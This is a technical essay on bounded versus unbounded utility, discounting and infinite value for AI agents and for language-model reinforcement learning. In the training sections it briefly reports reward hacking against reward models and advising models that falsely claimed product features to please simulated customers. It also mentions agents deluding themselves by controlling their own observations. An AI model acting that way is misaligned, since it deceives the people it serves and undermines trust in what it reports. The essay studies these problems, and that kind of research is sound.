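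Russell and Isaacs end by admitting that they aren't sure what to think. They discuss a Methuselah who would pay a dollar for any chance of a longer life, however small, provided the life was long enough. His preferences seem perfectly sensible to Russell and Isaacs, but no bounded utility function can represent them.

### Divergence under a universal prior

An agent can avoid casinos, but if it reasons as AIXI does, it can't avoid gambles of this kind. De Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considered a simple agent that gives an unknown environment a number and gets a number back. He proved that a computable utility function has finite expected values in this setting if and only if it is bounded. De Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, extended the result to agents that act and perceive step by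 step. The later theorem has three conditions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a positive probability, and a program can calculate a positive lower limit on that probability from the environment's description. AIXI's starting weights meet this condition.
- Utility depends only on what the agent perceives.
- Utility is "computably unbounded". Roughly, a program can look at the beginning of a history and guarantee a minimum utility for it, and there is no upper limit on these guarantees.

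Under these conditions, every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If utility is computably unbounded in both directions, expected utility is always undefined.

The proof uses enormous numbers that have short descriptions. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs on a fixed list prints before stopping. B is a relative of the busy beaver function, and for every computable function f, B(n) is larger than f(n) for infinitely many n. For each record-setting program, de Blanc constructs an environment that runs the program and then gives the agent perceptions whose utility is at least the number printed, whatever the agent does. The probabilities of these environments shrink no faster than some computable rate, so infinitely many of the environments contribute at least 1 each to the expected utility, and the sum cannot converge. The environments can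 be built to match everything the agent has seen so far, so experience doesn't solve the problem.

De Blanc lists four ways to avoid the theorem's conclusion and thinks a bounded utility function may be the simplest. The others are to consider fewer environments, use a utility function that no program can compute, or let utility depend on something other than perceptions. He finds the theorem's condition that utility depends only on perceptions the most philosophically questionable, since people care about their families and not just about their perceptions of them. The theorem therefore does not directly cover an agent that cares about how many good lives there really are, though he suggests the argument may extend to some such agents.

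### A gamble better than itself

In *Impossibility Results for Unbounded Utilities* (2022), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gives an argument that needs no particular prior. He does not even assume that the agent has a utility function or that its preferences are complete or transitive. He considers an endless series of prizes, each more than twice as good as the last, meaning that a 50% chance of the next prize (and otherwise nothing) is better than the current prize for certain.

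Suppose a gamble offers a 1/2 chance of nothing, a 1/4 chance of the first prize, a 1/8 chance of the second, and so on, and an even chance of each prize or nothing is better than getting the previous prize for certain. We can then improve every outcome by replacing nothing with an even chance of the first prize, the first prize with an even chance of the second, and so on. The chance of the first prize is now half of 1/2, the chance of the second is half of 1/4, and so on. The chance of nothing is half of (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ...), which is 1/2. These are the original probabilities, so if improving every outcome of a gamble improves the gamble, this gamble is better than itself.

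The problem gets worse if there is no limit to how bad outcomes can be. Suppose a gamble has payoffs of 1, −3, 9, −27 and so on, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on. The expected contributions are 0.5, −0.75, 1.125, −1.6875 and so on. If we pair the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, every pair has a negative total. If we leave the first by itself and pair the second with the third, the fourth with the fifth, and so on, every total is positive. An agent that judges the gamble by its parts will therefore reject it under one grouping and accept it under the other.

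Christiano considers bounding utility by far the easiest way out of the paradox, though he points out that we may not be free to choose how much we care about things. Several commenters would rather restrict the gambles, because the paradox doesn't arise if enormous prizes are improbable enough or if we never mix infinitely many gambles. Christiano replies that, given our real uncertainty, the expected number of happy people, for example, already seems to diverge like the expected payoff of the St Petersburg gamble. De Blanc's theorem supports him for agents with a universal prior, because such a prior penalises outcomes for complexity but not for size.

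### Tiny chances of enormous prizes

Fanaticism is letting a tiny probability of an enormous or infinite value outweigh any sure finite value. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows how reasonable steps can lead to it. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for ten years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the prize by ten and cuts its probability by 0.1%. After 50,000 trades, the person dies that night, having had less than one chance in 10^21 of living for 10^50,000 years.

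Suppose the devil makes the same offers to an agent with the utility function U, but in lives rather than years. The agent accepts the first 11 trades, which give it a 98.9 per cent chance of a hundred billion lives. It refuses the twelfth, because a trillion lives are hardly better and the risk is higher.

A prize with probability p can add at most p to expected utility, even if the prize is infinite. A billion certain lives have a utility of 0.095, so no prize with a probability below 9.5 per cent can compensate for losing them. The agent still accepts long odds when little is at stake. One certain life has a utility of about 10^−10, so the agent would give it up for a one-in-a-billion chance of a hundred billion lives.

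### The ceiling in an infinite world

How much an act adds to U depends on how much good already exists. The table shows how much a billion extra good lives add to U.

| Good lives that exist anyway | Increase in U from a billion more |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.095 |
| 10^11 | about 0.000004 |
| Infinitely many | 0 |

If the world already contains infinitely many good lives, U scores it 1, and no act that leaves infinitely many of them can change that score. A ceiling on the value of the whole world therefore brings back infinitarian paralysis. It also makes an endless stream with two good lives each year, (2, 2, 2, ...), only as good as (1, 1, 1, ...). U ranks such streams completely and satisfies finite anonymity and stationarity, but it violates Pareto, though only among worlds that are already infinitely good.

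With U, the existence of m other lives multiplies the value of any change by exp(−m/10^10). If m is finite and does not depend on the agent's choice or luck, this factor is the same for every option, so U ranks the options as if those other lives did not exist. However, helping people matters less relative to anything else in the objective, such as the cost of electricity. In an infinite world the factor is zero, so U gives every option the same value.

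A ceiling on utility prevents the paralysis that, in Bostrom's argument, follows from the mere possibility of an infinite world. If an agent gives a 99 per cent probability to an infinite world and 1 per cent to an otherwise empty one, a billion extra lives add about 0.00095 to its expected utility. The infinite possibility has no effect on the agent's choices, and only certainty that the world is infinitely good would paralyse it completely. But this leads to strange choices. Suppose one act would save a billion lives if the world is infinite, and another would save a single life if it isn't. The agent chooses the second, although it is 99 per cent sure that this will achieve nothing.

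### A ceiling on the difference an act makes

We could avoid this by capping the difference an act makes instead of the value of the world. A billion extra lives would then add 0.095 wherever they occur, even in an infinite world. For U, this means dividing out the factor exp(−m/10^10) before m becomes infinite. The resulting formula has no lower limit for losses, so a designer would also have to add one, for instance by counting a billion fewer lives as −0.095.

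The first drawback is that a difference has to be measured from a baseline. Suppose 20 billion people are in danger. One plan saves half of them for certain, and another has an even chance of saving all or none. If the baseline is that everyone dies, the certain plan scores 0.63 and the gamble 0.43. If the baseline is that everyone lives, the certain plan loses 0.63 and the gamble loses only 0.43. The agent picks the certain plan in the first case and the gamble in the second, although the possible outcomes are the same, so the designer has to decide what counts as doing nothing.

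The ceiling also depends on what counts as one act. Saving 20 billion lives scores 0.86 as a single act but 1.26 as two acts of 10 billion each. If an immortal agent adds up the scores of its acts, the ceiling only limits the reward per step, and the endless sum can be infinite again. If the ceiling applies to everything the agent ever does, its later acts count for little once it has done a lot of good, and two policies that each add infinitely many lives are tied. So this approach works for finite acts in an infinite world but doesn't help an agent compare endless futures.

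### The price of avoiding fanaticism

Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of uncertain prospects is reckless, timid or non-transitive. Recklessness is their name for the fanatical preference for tiny chances of huge but finite prizes. On a timid theory, there are cases where no increase in a prize, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability. A non-transitive theory can rank A above B and B above C without ranking A above C. The devil's offers show why these are the only options. If a transitive theory ranks each new ticket above the one before it, it must also rank the last ticket above the first, which is reckless. An agent that maximises expected value can therefore avoid recklessness only if its utility function has a ceiling.

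A ceiling on utility makes an agent timid, which can look very bad. Suppose a raffle has a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. We modify it so that, if it wins, it usually saves 10,000 but fails one time in a hundred, in which case it saves 999. The next version usually saves 100,000 but only 998 if it fails, and so on. Each change seems clearly an improvement, but after a thousand of them a failure saves nobody, and a timid agent must reject one of the changes. An agent with the utility function U refuses to go from a trillion lives to ten trillion, giving up a 9.9 per cent chance of nine trillion extra lives to avoid a 0.1 per cent chance of saving one life fewer.

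Another objection is that choices can depend on distant events that nobody can affect. Suppose there is an even chance that a remote galaxy contains a trillion good lives. One act creates a trillion times as many lives here, but only if the distant ones exist. A second act creates a trillion lives, but only if a separate event occurs that is a trillion times less likely. An agent with the utility function U prefers the second act, because the first adds lives only when U is already almost 1. A ceiling on differences avoids this problem, but not the raffle problem.

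Critics of bounded utility functions also need to be careful with this objection, however. Russell (2021) examines it in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, and his work on the subject includes a theorem that is a problem for both sides. If lives we can't affect should never influence our choices, and large enough gains far away can make up for losses nearby, then stochastic dominance must be false. Stochastic dominance, one of the least controversial principles in decision theory, is the principle that one gamble is at least as good as another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching each level of value.

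The limit on badness is harder to defend than the limit on goodness. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, further years of suffering don't seem less bad because many came before them. They also consider ignoring small probabilities, but this can fail when a prospect has so many possible outcomes that each is improbable. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* suggests another way to resist some long shots. The economist Robert Aumann argued that without an upper limit on utility, some gamble with a tiny chance of success must beat a long and happy life. The paper replies that this does not follow if a long and happy life itself has infinite utility.

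### Ord's infinite sums

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks we should keep our values and improve the arithmetic. In *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), he calls bounded utility and discounting premature because they change how we rank options even when everything is finite. If utility is bounded, for example, the value of creating another happy life depends on how many other people there are.

Ord uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the ordinary real numbers to include infinite and infinitely small ones. A hyperreal number corresponds to an endless list of real numbers, and the value of an infinite sum is the list of its running totals:

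1 + 1 + 1 + ... = [1, 2, 3, ...] = ω

2 + 2 + 2 + ... = [2, 4, 6, ...] = 2ω

The second value is exactly twice the first. Removing the first 1 from (1, 1, 1, ...) gives (0, 1, 1, ...), whose value is ω − 1. Saving a billion lives in an infinite world therefore raises its value by exactly a billion. The method satisfies Pareto and finite anonymity. It also counts gains too rare to affect an average. For example, a stream with a 1 at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and 0 elsewhere, has a hyperreal sum of about √ω.

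We need a rule called a free ultrafilter to tell when two lists stand for the same number. It labels some sets of positions "large", and two lists are equal if they agree at a large set of positions. Any set that leaves out only finitely many positions is large, exactly one of any set and its complement is large, and the overlap of any two large sets is large. Many ultrafilters satisfy these conditions, and the choice between them sometimes changes the sum. For example, the running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + ... are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3, .... The sum is ω/2 + 1/2 if the set of odd positions is large, and −ω/2 if the set of even positions is large.

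Ord prefers to call one stream better than another only if it is better under every ultrafilter. His ranking is exactly the overtaking rule, but it also provides numbers for further calculations. Fixing one ultrafilter makes the ranking complete but violates stationarity. Suppose the ultrafilter contains the set of odd positions. The running totals of (1, 0, 1, 0, ...) exceed those of (0, 1, 0, 1, ...) by 1 at odd positions and equal them at even positions, so the first stream is better by 1. If we put a 0 before each stream, the lead moves to the even positions and the streams become equal. A programmer also could not write down the chosen ultrafilter, because its existence depends on the axiom of choice.

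The sum also depends on the order of its terms. In the St Petersburg gamble, adding the contributions toss by toss gives 1 + 1 + 1 + ... = ω. Ord instead goes through the possible prizes 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, most of which have probability zero. This gives 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 1 + ..., which is only about log₂ ω. Both values are infinite, so the ticket is still worth more than any prize it can pay, and Lin's problem remains. Ord's best guess is that we should give up the principle that a gamble can't be worth more than all its possible outcomes.

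His theory is also fanatical, as he acknowledges, because any ordinary positive probability of ω outweighs every finite value. He suspects that the solution is a limit on what morality can demand, so that a person may sometimes choose the second-best option. That might reassure a person, but it doesn't apply to an agent built to maximise its objective. Hyperreal sums therefore handle infinite worlds much better than a ceiling on utility does, but they handle infinite gambles much worse.

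### Rewards as real numbers

Except for Ord's sums, the objectives described so far assign ordinary real numbers to rewards or histories. Designers rarely discuss this choice, but Alexander (2020), in *The Archimedean trap*, argues that it is a serious limitation. Suppose there is an endless series of outcomes, each significantly better than the last, and one further outcome significantly better than all of them. For example, the series could be worlds with one billion, two billion, three billion and so on good lives, and the further outcome could be a world with infinitely many. If a significant improvement must raise the score by at least some fixed positive amount r, the scores in the series eventually pass any real number, including the score of the best outcome, so no real-valued scoring can preserve all the significant differences.

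The utility function U avoids the contradiction because each additional billion lives adds less to the score. The first billion adds 0.095 and the second adds 0.086, so the score approaches 1 without reaching it. Alexander himself notes that any real-valued scoring that preserves the order of such outcomes must have diminishing returns.

Alexander concludes that traditional reinforcement learning will probably not lead to artificial general intelligence, because a generally intelligent system should be able to attempt tasks with values of this kind. In one of his examples, a red button always gives a reward of 1, while a blue button gives ω on its 1st, 2nd, 4th, 8th press and so on, and 0 on every other press. If a designer replaces ω with a million, the gaps between blue rewards eventually exceed a million presses, and the agent learns to press red. The designer could make the blue rewards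 grow with the gaps, but Alexander replies that this builds the right answer into the reward and would be unworkable in complicated environments.

His theorem is correct, but it assumes that scores must keep a fixed gap. Choosing the best outcome only requires scores in the right order. For example, we can score a finite record of j blue prizes and k red ones as j + k/(k + 1). This score is an ordinary real number, and a record with more blue prizes always scores higher, however many red ones the other has. The difficulty arises when a score must also be a sum of rewards for single steps, or when chance is involved. If any nonzero probability of one outcome is better than the certainty of another, no real-valued utility function can represent that preference by its expected value. Real-valued utilities therefore cannot represent some serious views about infinite value, including Ord's.

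The conclusion about general intelligence doesn't follow, because a system can work on a problem without receiving rewards that measure the value of every possible solution. For example, a reward of 1 for a valid proof and 0 for an invalid one could train a program to prove theorems about infinite numbers. A stronger version of his argument would have to show that such rewards can't produce the required abilities, which the theorem doesn't address.

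Computers can't represent every real number. In the usual 64-bit format, numbers just below 1 are about 10^−16 apart, so a program that stores U this way rounds it to exactly 1 once there are about 375 billion good lives. Storing the difference between U and 1 instead would raise the limit to about 7 trillion. Beyond the limit, further lives add nothing to the stored score, although the world is still finite.

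## Finite episodes and bounded scores in the training of language models

Language models are AI systems that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers first train them to predict the next token in a large body of text, then train them to imitate good answers, and finally use reinforcement learning to make them write answers that score well. In this last stage the return is nearly always undiscounted. It stays finite because every episode ends, and often also because the whole episode earns a single bounded score.

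### One response, one score

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe this training as a Markov decision process. The state is the user's prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is the old one with that token added, so all the randomness comes from the model's choices. An episode is one response, which ends when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. Every reward before the end is usually 0, so a 500-token response usually receives 499 zeros followed by a score.

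The score can come from a reward model, a checker or a grading model. A reward model is a separate network that predicts which answers people would prefer. A checker is a program that, for example, compares a final answer with the known solution or runs code against tests. It often gives 1 for success and 0 for failure. A grading model is another language model instructed to rate the response.

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on mathematics, programming and logic problems, using programs to check the answers. According to the company's report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the score combined a reward for a correct answer with one for the right format. Responses could be up to 32,768 tokens long at first and 65,536 later. For the next model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added reward models for helpfulness and safety.

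When a language model works as an agent, for example by searching the web and running programs, an episode covers a whole task. In *ReflectPO* (2026), it lasts until the agent gives its final response or reaches a limit on the number of steps. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes real tasks as requiring dozens of tool calls. The score often still comes at the end, which makes learning hard because a final score gives little information about which calls caused the success or failure (*Choosing Before Acting*, 2026). *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) therefore adds a second score for failed attempts, based on how close they came to succeeding.

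### The training objective

Developers usually try to maximise

expected score − β × (drift from a reference model)

The reference model is typically the model before reinforcement learning. The drift is the average, over the trained model's responses, of ln(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), where π(y|x) and π_ref(y|x) are the probabilities of response y to prompt x under the trained model and the reference model. If every such response were 1,000 times as probable under the trained model as under the reference model, the drift would be ln 1,000, or about 6.9. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, so the penalty would be only about 0.007, and a small gain in score could outweigh the penalty for a large change in behaviour. DeepSeek also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 training steps, so the penalty limited how fast the model drifted more than how far it drifted in total.

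Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, apply the penalty at each token, so their rewards before the end are not exactly 0. The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithms for the tokens add up to the logarithm for the whole response. When γ is 1, the return is therefore the score minus β times that total logarithm, and the average return is the objective above.

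The objective averages scores over prompts rather than adding them up across successive conversations, so a model could answer prompts forever without its objective becoming infinite.

### Why developers leave out the discount

Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models set γ to 1, and *Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) calls this common practice. According to *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025), the purpose is to avoid penalising long responses relative to short ones.

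With a single score at the end, a discount would multiply that score by γ once for each earlier token. At γ = 0.99, a correct answer would be worth 0.37 after 100 tokens, 0.00004 after 1,000 and about 10^−143 after 32,768. The model would have a strong incentive to answer briefly, even if that made it more likely to be wrong. Yang and colleagues suggest that a milder discount might help keep responses short, but few researchers have tried it.

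The return also stays finite without a discount. *GRPO-λ* (2025) writes the return as γ^T times the final reward, where T is the episode length, and this product lies between 0 and 1 for any γ from 0 to 1.

### The cut-off compared with a discount

The table shows how two agents value each part of an infinite stream with a reward of 1 at the first step, at step 1,000, and at every later step. One agent doesn't discount, and its episode ends at step 1,000. The other discounts with γ = 0.99, and its episode never ends.

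| Part of the stream | γ = 1, episode of 1,000 steps | γ = 0.99, no end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 at the first step | 1 | 1 |
| 1 at step 1,000 | 1 | about 0.00004 |
| 1 at every step from 1,001 on | 0 | about 0.004 |

The undiscounted agent gives equal weight to rewards at the first and thousandth steps but ignores the endless rewards after step 1,000. The discounting agent values those later rewards, taken together, about 99 times as much as the reward at step 1,000, but it would give up all of them and the reward at step 1,000 for one hundredth of the reward at the first step.

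A fixed cut-off violates Pareto and finite anonymity, as a fixed lifetime for AIXI does. It also violates stationarity. If the cut-off comes after step 1,000, a stream with a single reward at step 1,000 is better than a stream of zeros. But if we put a 0 before both streams, the reward moves to step 1,001 and the two streams become equal.

Unlike AIXI, whose lifetime is fixed, a language model can end an episode before its limit. An undiscounted score doesn't reward stopping early, so the model may use every available step, like Hutter's lazy agent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's responses grew much longer during training, but the extra length seems to have been useful, since the model's average accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Developers who want shorter responses usually change the score instead of the discount. One method in the survey by Yang and colleagues gives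 0 to any response over a length limit and lowers the limit as training goes on.

Longer episodes let the return reflect later effects. If a programming agent's episode ends when it submits its code, a fault that appears a week later cannot lower its score, but the same fault could if the episode included a month of maintenance.

Even a long episode is finite. If the agent gets a single score of at most 1, its return can't exceed 1 however long the task takes. If it can get a reward of up to 1 at each of N steps, its return can't exceed N. The agent only has to compare the finite beginnings of reward sequences such as (2, 2, 2, ...) and (1, 1, 1, ...), and even a million-step episode leaves out infinitely many later steps. Designers can't simply remove the end of an episode when the score is given there, because the agent would never receive it.

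### Bounded scores

A reward model's scores have no natural upper limit, and a language model can learn to get very high scores without writing better answers. This is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designers would not want. Fu and colleagues recommend limiting the reward. They take the difference d between the score of the response and that of a reference response, and use

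1/(1 + exp(−d))

as the reward. This is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.88 when d is 2, 0.993 when d is 5, and never more than 1. It is also the probability, according to the reward model, that a rater would prefer the response to the reference.

They tested this on Gemma2-2B, a small language model, and used another model to compare its answers with those it gave before reinforcement learning. After training with the raw scores, its answers won only 0.1 per cent of the comparisons on a standard test that adjusts for answer length. With the bounded reward, they won 71 per cent. Limiting the scores was not enough by itself, since clipping them to within one standard deviation of their average failed completely, perhaps because the average rises as the model learns to get higher scores, and the limit rises with it.

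As with the Atari agents, the main reasons for limiting rewards concern training. Very large rewards make returns vary widely and so harder for a network to predict. Fu and colleagues prove that if every reward lies between −1 and 1, the variance of the return is at most 1/(1 − γ)². This formula gives no bound when the discount factor γ is 1, the usual setting, so the finite length of the episode has to keep the variance bounded.

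The bounded reward ranks any two responses in the same order as the raw score, but it changes the agent's choices under uncertainty. A guaranteed d of 2 earns 0.88, while an even chance of 0 or 10 earns 0.75, although its average raw score is higher. If a checker gives only 0 or 1, maximising the expected score means maximising the probability of passing, and a response that is better than a pass earns nothing extra.

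DeepSeek's training method limits the effect of large scores in another way. It samples 16 responses to each question, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides by their standard deviation. If 4 of the 16 responses score 1 and the rest score 0, each correct response gets about 1.73 and each wrong one gets about −0.58. A response that scored a billion while the others scored 0 would get only about 3.9.

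### What the score judges

The episode limits which rewards count towards the return, but not what a grader can consider when setting them. A grader can score a short response by the effects it would have centuries later.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses this distinction in a training method meant to make agents safer. An ordinary agent learns to maximise its immediate reward plus the expected sum of its later rewards. The MONA agent learns to maximise only its immediate reward, which is equivalent to setting γ to 0. But this reward includes an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent can therefore learn to take actions whose benefits come much later, although its return covers a single step.

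Infinite futures can enter in the same way. Suppose a prompt describes two plans for a society that will last for ever. Plan A gives the generations well-being of (2, 2, 2, ...), and plan B gives them (1000, 1, 1, ...). The language model recommends one of the plans in 300 tokens, and a grading model scores the recommendation between 0 and 1. The return is a single finite number, but the grading model has to compare two infinite streams to choose it:

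- By total well-being, the plans are equal, because both totals are infinite.
- By average well-being, A is better, with 2 against 1.
- With a discount factor of 0.99 per generation, B is better, with 1,099 against 200.
- By the total for the first hundred generations, B is again better, with 1,099 against 200.

The same episode could therefore train the model to recommend either plan, depending on the grader's method. If the grader had to give every possible stream a number, Basu and Mitra's theorem would apply to its scores as it does to returns, so they could not satisfy both Pareto and finite anonymity. A ten-point scale is even more restrictive because it can distinguish only ten levels of value.

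A grader can compare responses in pairs without giving them numbers, but developers often use such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives every response a numerical score. In the standard method, raters choose the better of two responses, and developers fit the scores to those choices. The reward model will therefore rank two infinite futures even if some raters think they can't be compared.

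Limiting the score doesn't prevent fanaticism in the grader either. Suppose one response recommends saving a million lives for certain, and another recommends taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of endless paradise. A grader that assigns infinite value to paradise and ranks responses by expected value will prefer the second. If it gives 1 to the response it prefers and 0 to the other, its scores are bounded, but they still reward the model for recommending the tiny chance of paradise.

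Such cases are probably rare in current training. Nearly all the reward functions in the survey by Yang and colleagues apply to tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, or tasks where raters can compare pairs of responses. A program that checks a sum doesn't evaluate the distant future. But there is already evidence that which nearer consequences a grader considers can change what a model learns.

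Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained language models to advise simulated customers, for example on which television to buy. In one version, a second language model rated the advice immediately after the customer's decision. In the other, the rating model first saw a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the television had the resolution the customer wanted. With immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose during training, but their actual benefit became negative, and the advising model sometimes claimed features that the products lacked. When the rating model saw the later outcome, both satisfaction and benefit rose. The advising model's part ended at the same point in both versions, so the improvement didn't require a longer episode.

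Liang and colleagues define a customer's benefit in their theory as a discounted sum over a finite period after the conversation. A discount factor and a horizon therefore reappear in the quantity that the grader is supposed to estimate. Extending that period for ever would raise the usual questions about infinite streams, even though the model's return would still be one score. (Whether the trained model comes to value anything beyond its score is a separate question.)

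### Agents with a shorter horizon than their principal

An agent's principal, the person it works for, may care about a longer period than the agent's episode covers. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem for an agent with a budget. Rewards add to the budget or reduce it, and the agent has to stop if the budget reaches zero. The agent ignores any loss beyond its budget, though the principal may have to bear it.

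In one of their examples, the agent starts with $1 and chooses between two coins in each round. The silver coin always pays $1, and the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal probability. Over n rounds, always choosing silver earns n dollars. Choosing gold first and silver afterwards either earns 10 + (n − 1) dollars or loses the $1 budget, so on average it earns (n + 8)/2 dollars. The gamble therefore earns more on average than always choosing silver when there are 3 rounds ($5.50 against $3), but less when there are 10 ($9 against $10).

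An agent that plans for 3 rounds will therefore prefer the gamble, although a principal who cares about 10 rounds would prefer the safe plan. This is true even if the principal pays at most the $1 budget. If the principal must pay the full $10, the gamble earns (n − 1)/2 dollars on average, which is worse than the safe plan for any number of rounds.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that an agent with a large enough budget picks the action with the highest expected reward. A small budget encourages risk over a short horizon and caution over a long one. They also argue informally that, as the horizon grows without limit, even a slight improvement in the chance of survival can become decisive. A principal who cares about an endless future may therefore want an agent to be much more cautious than a short episode gives it reason to be.

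Larger penalties may not help. In another of their examples, an assistant has one answer left to give, and the user will leave if their total satisfaction, now 10, falls to zero. A moderate answer has a 90 per cent chance of adding 10 and a 10 per cent chance of subtracting 20. A very detailed answer has a 95 per cent chance of adding 10 and a 5 per cent chance of subtracting 100. The moderate answer has the higher expected value, 7 against 4.5. But the assistant counts any loss as at most 10, so it prefers the very detailed answer, which it values at 9 against 8 for the moderate one. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 would not change these values.

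These results assume a single resource, known probabilities and a perfectly rational agent. The paper also includes a small test of the coin game on five language models. The three models designed for extended reasoning chose silver with 10 rounds and, when they had enough time to reason, gold with 3 rounds. The other two chose silver in both cases. Jarne Ornia and colleagues caution that the test was not meant to provide statistically significant results.

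A grader could correct for the short horizon without lengthening the episode. In the coin game, an agent with any money left after round 3 could earn at least $7 more for its principal in the next seven rounds. If the grader adds $7 to the score of any such agent, the safe plan scores 10 and the gamble 9, so an agent that plays only 3 rounds will choose silver. This works only if the grader has a rough estimate of what the later rounds are worth.

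## People and places outside the agent's reward stream

The Atari agents, AIXI and language models in training all receive rewards one after another along the agent's own timeline. But the universe may be infinite in space too. Suppose an agent's reward at each step were the total well-being of everyone alive at that moment. If infinitely many people each had a well-being of 1, the first reward would be infinite, and no discount on later steps could make it finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson (2023), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, note that someone who discounts to avoid infinities might also have to discount for distance in space. Bostrom cites the philosopher Derek Parfit, who thought nobody would accept caring less about the effects of our acts at some rate per yard of distance.

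Real agents avoid infinite rewards because they calculate each reward from a finite amount of data. This settles the question of infinite populations by leaving nearly everyone out of the calculation. A designer who wants to include the people left out has to decide how to add them up.

### People have no natural order

Suppose a world contains infinitely many happy people, H₁, H₂, H₃ and so on, each with a well-being of 1, and infinitely many unhappy people, U₁, U₂, U₃ and so on, each with a well-being of −1. They live in an endless row of houses, in this order:

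H₁, H₂, U₁, H₃, H₄, U₂, ...

The running totals are 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 2, ..., which grow without limit. But the same people could live in this order instead:

H₁, U₁, U₂, H₂, U₃, U₄, ...

Now the running totals are 1, 0, −1, 0, −1, −2, ..., which fall without limit. Everyone has exactly one house in each arrangement and the same well-being in both, but the overtaking rule ranks the first arrangement above an empty world and the second below it.

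Discounting doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a robot visits one house per step and receives the occupant's well-being as its reward. With γ at 0.99, its return is about 34 if it meets people in the first order and −33 if it meets them in the second. The robot could therefore turn a bad return into a good one by changing its route, without helping anybody.

Bostrom discusses a similar rearrangement of guests in a hotel with infinitely many rooms. He argues that people have no natural order that matters ethically, and that ranking the arrangements differently conflicts with the utilitarian idea that everybody counts equally wherever they live. But he allows that accepting this conflict might be a minor concession, since it affects only rearrangements of infinitely many people. A rule that ignores order avoids the concession but can't determine whether this population is better than none.

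### Adding up by time or by person

Even when events have an order in time, adding up well-being by time can conflict with adding it up by person. *Infinite Utility* (Jonsson 2021) adapts an example from the philosopher James Cain. One person is born in each period and lives for two periods, the first bad and the second good. The first person has a well-being of −2 and then 4, the second −8 and then 16, the third −32 and then 64, and so on. Everyone has a life well worth living, but the totals for successive periods are −2, −4, −16 and so on. This world is better than one where the same people always have a well-being of 0 if we apply the Pareto principle to people, but worse if we apply it to times.

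The conflict does not depend on enormous values. In the following example, well-being always stays between −1 and 1:

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | Period 4 | Lifetime total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | −1/2 | 2/3 | | | 1/6 |
| Person 2 | | −3/4 | 4/5 | | 1/20 |
| Person 3 | | | −5/6 | 6/7 | 1/42 |
| Person 4 | | | | −7/8 | 1/72 (with 8/9 in period 5) |
| Total for the period | −1/2 | −1/12 | −1/30 | −1/56 | |

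If the pattern continues forever, the period totals add up to about −0.69, while the lifetime totals add up to about 0.31. An agent that receives each period's total as its reward gets only negative rewards, so it prefers an empty world, whatever its discount factor. An agent that receives each person's lifetime total when that person dies gets only positive rewards. A designer might choose between these two ways of recording well-being for convenience, but the choice would determine whether the agent prefers this world to an empty one.

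The same conflict arises between people and places. Wilkinson (2020), in *Infinite aggregation*, explains that a theory can hold either that improving every region of space and time makes a world better or that improving every person's life does, but not both.

Jonsson considers Cain's objection to adding up by time decisive. But Amanda Askell has shown that adding up by person leaves most pairs of infinite worlds incomparable. Jonsson gives the example of a society that can conserve a resource, so that successive generations have a well-being of (2, 2, 2, ...), or deplete it, which gives (3, 3, 1, 1, 1, ...). The choice affects who meets whom and therefore who is born, so the two futures eventually have nobody in common. A rule that compares each person's life in one future with the same person's life in the other can't rank the two futures.

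Jonsson proposes comparing the person born at each time in one future with the person born at that time in the other. He bases this on Parfit's view that it makes no moral difference if a choice changes the identities of future people. By this comparison, conservation is better, because everyone from the third generation on has 2 rather than 1. Cain's world is also better than a world of zeros, because the person born at each time has a good life. A designer could follow this proposal by setting an agent's successive rewards to people's lifetime well-being, in order of birth. But Jonsson assumes one birth per period, and dates of birth can't order infinitely many people born at the same time.

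### Observations, models and effects

Most learning agents receive rewards that depend only on what they observe. Such an agent has no reason to care whether people beyond its sensors are happy or miserable, however many there are, unless they affect what it observes later. This indifference violates the Pareto principle for people. Such rewards also give the agent a reason to delude itself by controlling its own observations, for example by putting a photograph of a happy crowd in front of its camera.

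In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2015) argues that designers can avoid self-delusion by defining utility over a model of the world. His agent looks for the program that best explains everything it has observed, and the utility function evaluates the world as that program describes it. If the camera shows a happy crowd but the best explanation is a photograph in front of the lens, the photograph doesn't count as a happy crowd. The utility function can also count people the agent will never see. But if the model contains infinitely many people, the designer needs a rule for adding up their well-being. Adding it up in the order the program stored them could give a growing or a falling total, depending on that order, as in the row of houses.

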